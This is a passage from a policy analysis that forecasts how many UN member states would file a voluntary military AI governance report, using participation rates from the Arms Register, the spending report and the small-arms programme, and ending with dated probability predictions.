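According to Wezeman and Wezeman, 70 of 193 member states (36 per cent) filed in the 2023 round of the Register. Among the optional items, 12 states reported their holdings and four reported purchases from their own industry. If states responded to a military AI governance report at the same rates, about 70 would file. About 12 would list the AI systems they already had in service, which correspond to holdings. About four would report what their own laboratories and contractors were building for the armed forces, which corresponds to domestic purchases.

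Other requests to the UN's members suggest different totals:

| Request | States that answered | How it resembles a military AI governance report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views on military AI, 2025 | 31 | Same subject, but a one-off call for opinions |
| Spending report, 2025 | 66 | Covers a state's own forces |
| Register, 2023 | 70 | A yearly military return |
| Views on autonomous weapons, 2024 | 73 | Related subject, also one-off |
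| Small-arms programme, 2024 | 100 | Asks for descriptions of laws and procedures |

The lowest figure comes from the request closest in subject, and it is probably too low, because governments had only two months to reply and no form to fill in. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, compare the 31 replies with the 73 on autonomous weapons a year earlier, and suggest that states had more developed positions on those weapons or were better able to address them. Diplomats had been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. If that explains the gap, replies on military AI should increase as ministries develop their positions.

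The small-arms figure is probably too high an estimate for military AI, because the small-arms programme is 25 years old and many of the governments that report to it face problems with small arms at home.

A forecast of about 60 states seems reasonable, and anything from 40 to 85 would be unsurprising. Most of the 60 would be states that already take part in this kind of reporting. Wezeman and Wezeman found that around three-fifths of all states took part in none of the three arms and spending instruments they examined for 2023. Nearly half of the replies on military AI came from Europe.

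If the Register's proportions held, ten of the 60 would list their systems and three would describe domestic development. Figures on failed reviews or accidents might be even rarer, since none of the eight leading states that wrote to the UN in 2025 gave any. The small-arms reports seem more encouraging, because between a fifth and just over a third of the reporting governments had data on traced or diverted weapons. But they may be a poor guide to AI reporting, since a ministry that disclosed AI failures would expose its own shortcomings rather than mainly the conduct of criminals.

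### How AI rules differ from weapons data

A report on military AI governance would be easier to produce than a submission to the Register, because it would describe how a state behaves rather than what it trades and owns. An official could summarise an existing directive in an afternoon without revealing how many systems it covers.

UNIDIR (2024) lists several precedents in a study of possible confidence-building measures for AI. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention declare their legislation on one of the convention's forms, and in 2016 OSCE states adopted measures for sharing their national strategies and policies on cyber security. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) draws on research into such cyber measures. That research found that even unfriendly states are likely to exchange doctrines and explain how they organise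 their cyber forces, but are unlikely to let each other watch exercises. All this should make the reporting rate for AI higher than the Register's.

Descriptions also go out of date, and few states have updated those they filed under the Arms Trade Treaty. An official who has to describe the same directive every year may resend the same page or stop reporting.

Participation would fall after the first few years as states with little or no military AI stopped reporting. Most of the Register's decline came from states in a similar position, those with no transfers to declare. A nil return would also be harder to interpret. In the Register it means that a state bought no major weapons abroad, which is reassuring. In a report on AI rules it could mean that the armed forces use no AI, or that they use it without rules, so the form would need a separate box for each.

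Researchers disagree about how much a government can say about AI safety without helping an enemy. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a workshop organised by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) point out that work on a model's safety is largely separate from work on its performance, which is why AI companies often publish their safety research. By the same reasoning, a ministry could explain how it tests a system without disclosing what the system can do. Miotto, however, thinks states that have deployed advanced military AI are unlikely to admit its limits or biases, because doing so could expose gaps in their forces.

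Both can be right, because test procedures reveal less than test results. A rival learns almost nothing from hearing that a ministry tests target recognition in fog, but if it hears that the software failed, it learns when to attack. Governments will therefore probably be fairly willing to describe their tests but very reluctant to publish the results.

Outsiders would also have less chance of catching an omission. SIPRI could show that an American return left out 17 combat aircraft because other public sources had reported the deliveries. A software update leaves no such trace, and two drones that look identical may run different programs. The government filing the return may also be unsure how its own AI systems behave. Miotto cites research that questions whether tests can reliably show that these systems behave as designed.

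A second government holds mirror data on a military AI system only if it bought or sold the system or helped build it. Private companies know what they have delivered, and Shoker and colleagues note that companies and other non-government bodies develop most of the large general-purpose models. But those companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet about their contracts. Without a check, governments might be slightly more willing to file, because they would run little risk of contradiction, but each return would be less useful to its readers. If a state did not report its AI rules, no other government's return could fill the gap.

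Categories of military AI would become outdated faster than the Register's categories, which have changed slowly. Civilian and military uses also overlap. An intelligence unit may use the same translation model as a hospital, and its ministry may not think of the model as military AI. In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) lists rapid change and dual use among the problems that have contributed to deadlock in talks on governing military AI.

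Both problems would make lists of systems incomplete, but they would affect descriptions of rules less. A government could reduce the remaining confusion over terms by attaching its own definition of AI to its return. OSCE members took a similar approach in 2013, when they recognised that they had no agreed cyber vocabulary and decided to share their national terms, with a common glossary as a longer-term goal.

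These differences give little reason to change the forecast of 60 returns, because the ease of writing a description should raise the number and the likely loss of nil returns should lower it. Each return should, however, be less informative than an entry in the Register.

### Would the leading AI powers behave like exporters or spenders?

Sixty returns would be much more useful if they included the states with the most advanced military AI. The arms record is mixed on whether such states would report. Nine of the ten largest arms exporters filed a Register return for 2022, but four of the five largest military spenders did not file a spending report for that year.

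The United States and China both reported their arms transfers for 2022, but neither reported its military spending. Their general attitude to transparency cannot explain why they answered one request and not the other, so the reason must be something about the two requests or how each government handles them.

National law may help explain why large arms exporters report so regularly. Holtom and colleagues write that many of the largest exporters report because their own laws or regulations require it. By 2022, half of the top 20 exporters had reported for at least 27 of the Register's first 30 years, and the 15 largest that belonged to the Arms Trade Treaty had never missed an annual treaty report. A government that has to license every sale, and often account for it at home, can use the same records to report to the UN with little extra work.

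Governments are beginning to produce similar paperwork on military AI. American, British and Korean officials, for example, could answer basic questions about their rules and responsible bodies from documents they already have.

The leading states have also shown that they will write to the UN about AI. Eight of the nine examined earlier replied in 2025, compared with 31 of all 193 members. The eight included China and Russia, which have long reported only totals to the Register. They could treat a report on AI similarly, filing a page of principles and leaving the rest blank.

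Governments may even want to report, because a return would give them another place to claim credit for how they use military AI. The United States' *Explanation of vote* on the 2025 resolution called the country the "gold standard" for using AI and said its military had been the first to adopt ethical principles for AI in its operations.

Large powers may treat a military AI governance report more like the spending report than an export return, because it would describe their own forces. Export returns cover weapons that now belong to someone else. Large powers have been much more reticent about their own forces, and by 2020 China, India and Russia had never answered the Register's optional questions on holdings and domestic purchases. Exporters also gain little by staying silent, since they know the buyer may report the sale, while a government's AI rules involve no buyer who might disclose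 them.

Reporting on military AI would also face more political opposition than the Register does. No state voted against the Register in 2025, but the United States, Russia and Israel voted against a resolution that arranged three days of talks on military AI. American diplomats wrote that their government would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". A voluntary return would not give the UN control, but the diplomats opposed the talks as a possible first step towards a global regime, and a yearly UN form would look more like such a step than a three-day meeting did.

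The American position could change. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had voted for a similar resolution only a year earlier. American diplomats also said they welcomed engagement outside the UN, which suggests that they object more to the forum than to describing American policy. Similarly, the United States stopped reporting its military spending to the UN but continued to publish its budget in detail. Readers would lose more if China and Russia stayed silent than if the United States did, because the Chinese and Russian replies in 2025 disclosed little about their own rules.

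On this evidence, the United States and Russia would probably follow the spenders' pattern and most of the other leading states the exporters'. China could go either way:

| State | Position on the 2025 resolution | Forecast for an early round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republic of Korea | Sponsored it | Very likely to file |
| Netherlands | Sponsored it | Very likely to file |
| United Kingdom | Co-sponsored it | Very likely to file |
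| France | Co-sponsored it | Very likely to file |
| India | Neither opposed nor abstained | More likely than not, in general terms |
| China | Neither opposed nor abstained | About even, with principles and no figures |
| Israel | Voted against | Unlikely |
| Russia | Voted against | Unlikely, though less so in a forum it already accepts |
| United States | Voted against | Very unlikely before the presidential term ends in January 2029 |

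That would bring in about five of the nine. A reader could learn a lot about how the Netherlands or South Korea governs military AI, but perhaps nothing from the three countries that account for about half of the world's military spending.

### Which design choices have evidence behind them

Paid help for national officials has the strongest record of increasing reporting. Governments submitted more reports under both the Register and the Biological Weapons Convention while UN staff were training officials and prompting governments to report. For AI, each government would need a named contact with enough authority to get answers from the armed forces, the procurement office and the lawyers. UN members have set up a global directory of contacts for cyber security, and UNIDIR mentions exercises in which those contacts practise using it.

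In interim findings published by the United Nations in July 2026, the disarmament advisory board warned that wide technical gaps between states could create a two-tier system, in which weaker states cannot carry out some measures. Training would help narrow those gaps, although Holtom and colleagues caution that it will not increase reporting by itself. Funding can also be lost. According to the same UN document, almost $1.4 million for UNIDIR's database of national measures on biological weapons had to be returned to the original donor in 2025.

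There is also good evidence for forwarding existing reports, but governments have less to forward on AI. In October 2022, during the first year in which governments could forward their treaty reports to the Register, Holtom and colleagues found 18 public reports that authorised forwarding. Eleven of the states that wrote them already appeared in the Register, so forwarding added seven. No treaty yet produces regular reports on military AI. A government could instead let the Office for Disarmament Affairs use a strategy the government had already published, which would take one email. But a strategy written for another purpose would leave many of the form's questions unanswered.

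The evidence that a short form attracts more states is weak, and length is probably not what keeps most governments from reporting. The spending report has a single-figure form, but only three of the 30 states that reported for 2018 used it. The Register's three-year nil form did not prevent the fall to 39 returns for 2020.

A short common form would still make returns easier to compare. Five questions might be enough:

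- Which office is responsible for military AI?
- Which rules bind the armed forces?
- Who reviews a system before they use it?
- Who can switch it off?
- What has changed since the last return?

A government with nothing new to report could answer the last question in two words, and readers would know that its earlier answers still applied.

The case for a confidential tier is mixed. Of the governments that restricted their Arms Trade Treaty reports for 2024, ten had never published a report and eight had. Letting governments restrict a whole AI return might bring in some new participants, but the public might lose returns it would otherwise have seen. It would be safer to publish the answers about rules and let governments restrict only figures on accidents and refusals. Few officials might read those figures, just as few read the biological weapons returns.

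A meeting where governments could ask questions about the reports would do more to build trust than to increase the number of reports. The advisory board cited the spending report's fluctuating participation as an example of what happens to measures that stand alone. Under the OSCE's cyber measures, national experts are to meet at least three times a year. Informal exchanges like the three-day meeting on military AI in Geneva in June 2026 could serve the same purpose. Governments that expect hostile questions might decide not to file, however. There is also little evidence that meetings attract many new reports, since the small-arms programme gained only ten in the year of its review conference.

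Independent tracking has not clearly raised participation anywhere, but researchers outside government have found many of the known gaps in the arms returns. Trackers could apply to AI a test that UNIDIR reproduces from a UN expert group on outer space. The test is to identify, for each measure, who should carry it out and who will be able to confirm that they have. For example, if a government writes that a committee approves every targeting program, a national auditor might be able to confirm it, or the committee's published minutes might show it. If nobody could confirm the claim, a tracker should say so beside it.

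If money were short, it would be best spent on independent tracking and help for national officials. Helping officials brings in reports, and tracking gives governments a reason to fill them in properly.

### Could a weak report be worse than none?

A government that had filed a page of principles could point to it after an AI-assisted strike went wrong. The UN would count that government as a participant, and a member of parliament who saw it listed might assume that somebody had checked the answers. Governments that oppose binding rules could argue that the voluntary report should have time to work first. Thompson Chengeta, a law professor and member of the UN's advisory board, cautioned that minor technical gestures cannot restore trust that states have lost over fundamental questions of law.

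The arms record supports this objection only in part. A nearly empty return does count the same as a full one in official participation figures. But the Register did not prevent states from adopting a binding treaty in 2013, and it supplied most of that treaty's categories. The treaty came 22 years after the Register, however, and a similar delay would be long for rules on software.

Supporters of modest measures reply that such measures create contacts and habits. The advisory board thought that even informal steps on nuclear risks could build "habits and relationships" for later agreements. Shoker and colleagues argue that voluntary measures on AI can start small and develop into formal rules, which is useful when trust is low. An official reporting on military AI would have to find out who approves a system and who can stop it, and would then know whom to call in another capital when something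 went wrong.

The Register improved record-keeping in several exporting countries, but it was less successful at making reporting a habit. Pakistan and most South East Asian countries reported for years and then stopped. Reporting seems to continue as long as somebody in the ministry cares about it or somebody at the UN keeps asking for it.

Weak reports could give false reassurance, but the UN could easily reduce that danger by publishing every unanswered question beside the country's name. Readers would then see that a country that sent only a page of principles had left four questions blank. Under that rule, even a weak report would probably be better than none, mainly because ministries would have to find out how their own systems work. If the UN published only a list of participants, the critics would have the better argument.

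### Predictions that could prove wrong

The probabilities here are judgements based on the rates above. The last three predictions apply only if the General Assembly asks for a military AI governance report by the end of 2030.

| Prediction | Date for checking | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between 65 and 85 states will have filed a Register return for 2026 | 31 December 2027 | 80% |
| The Assembly will not have asked states for a yearly return on military AI in a common format | 31 December 2028 | 85% |
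| Between 40 and 85 states will file in the first round | One year after the first deadline | 70% |
| Fewer than 15 of them will say how many AI systems they refused or how many accidents occurred | One year after the first deadline | 85% |
| At most one of the United States, China and Russia will file | One year after the first deadline | 70% |

The second prediction will be tested soon. The advisory board is due to complete its recommendations in June 2027, so the Assembly could act on them that autumn. The board has already named voluntary declarations as one option for emerging technologies, but it expects measures in this field to remain incremental.

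If more than 85 states file reports in the first round, the small-arms programme will have been a better guide than the Register, and governments will have shown that they are more willing to describe rules than to list weapons. If two of the three largest powers file, military spending will have been the wrong comparison.
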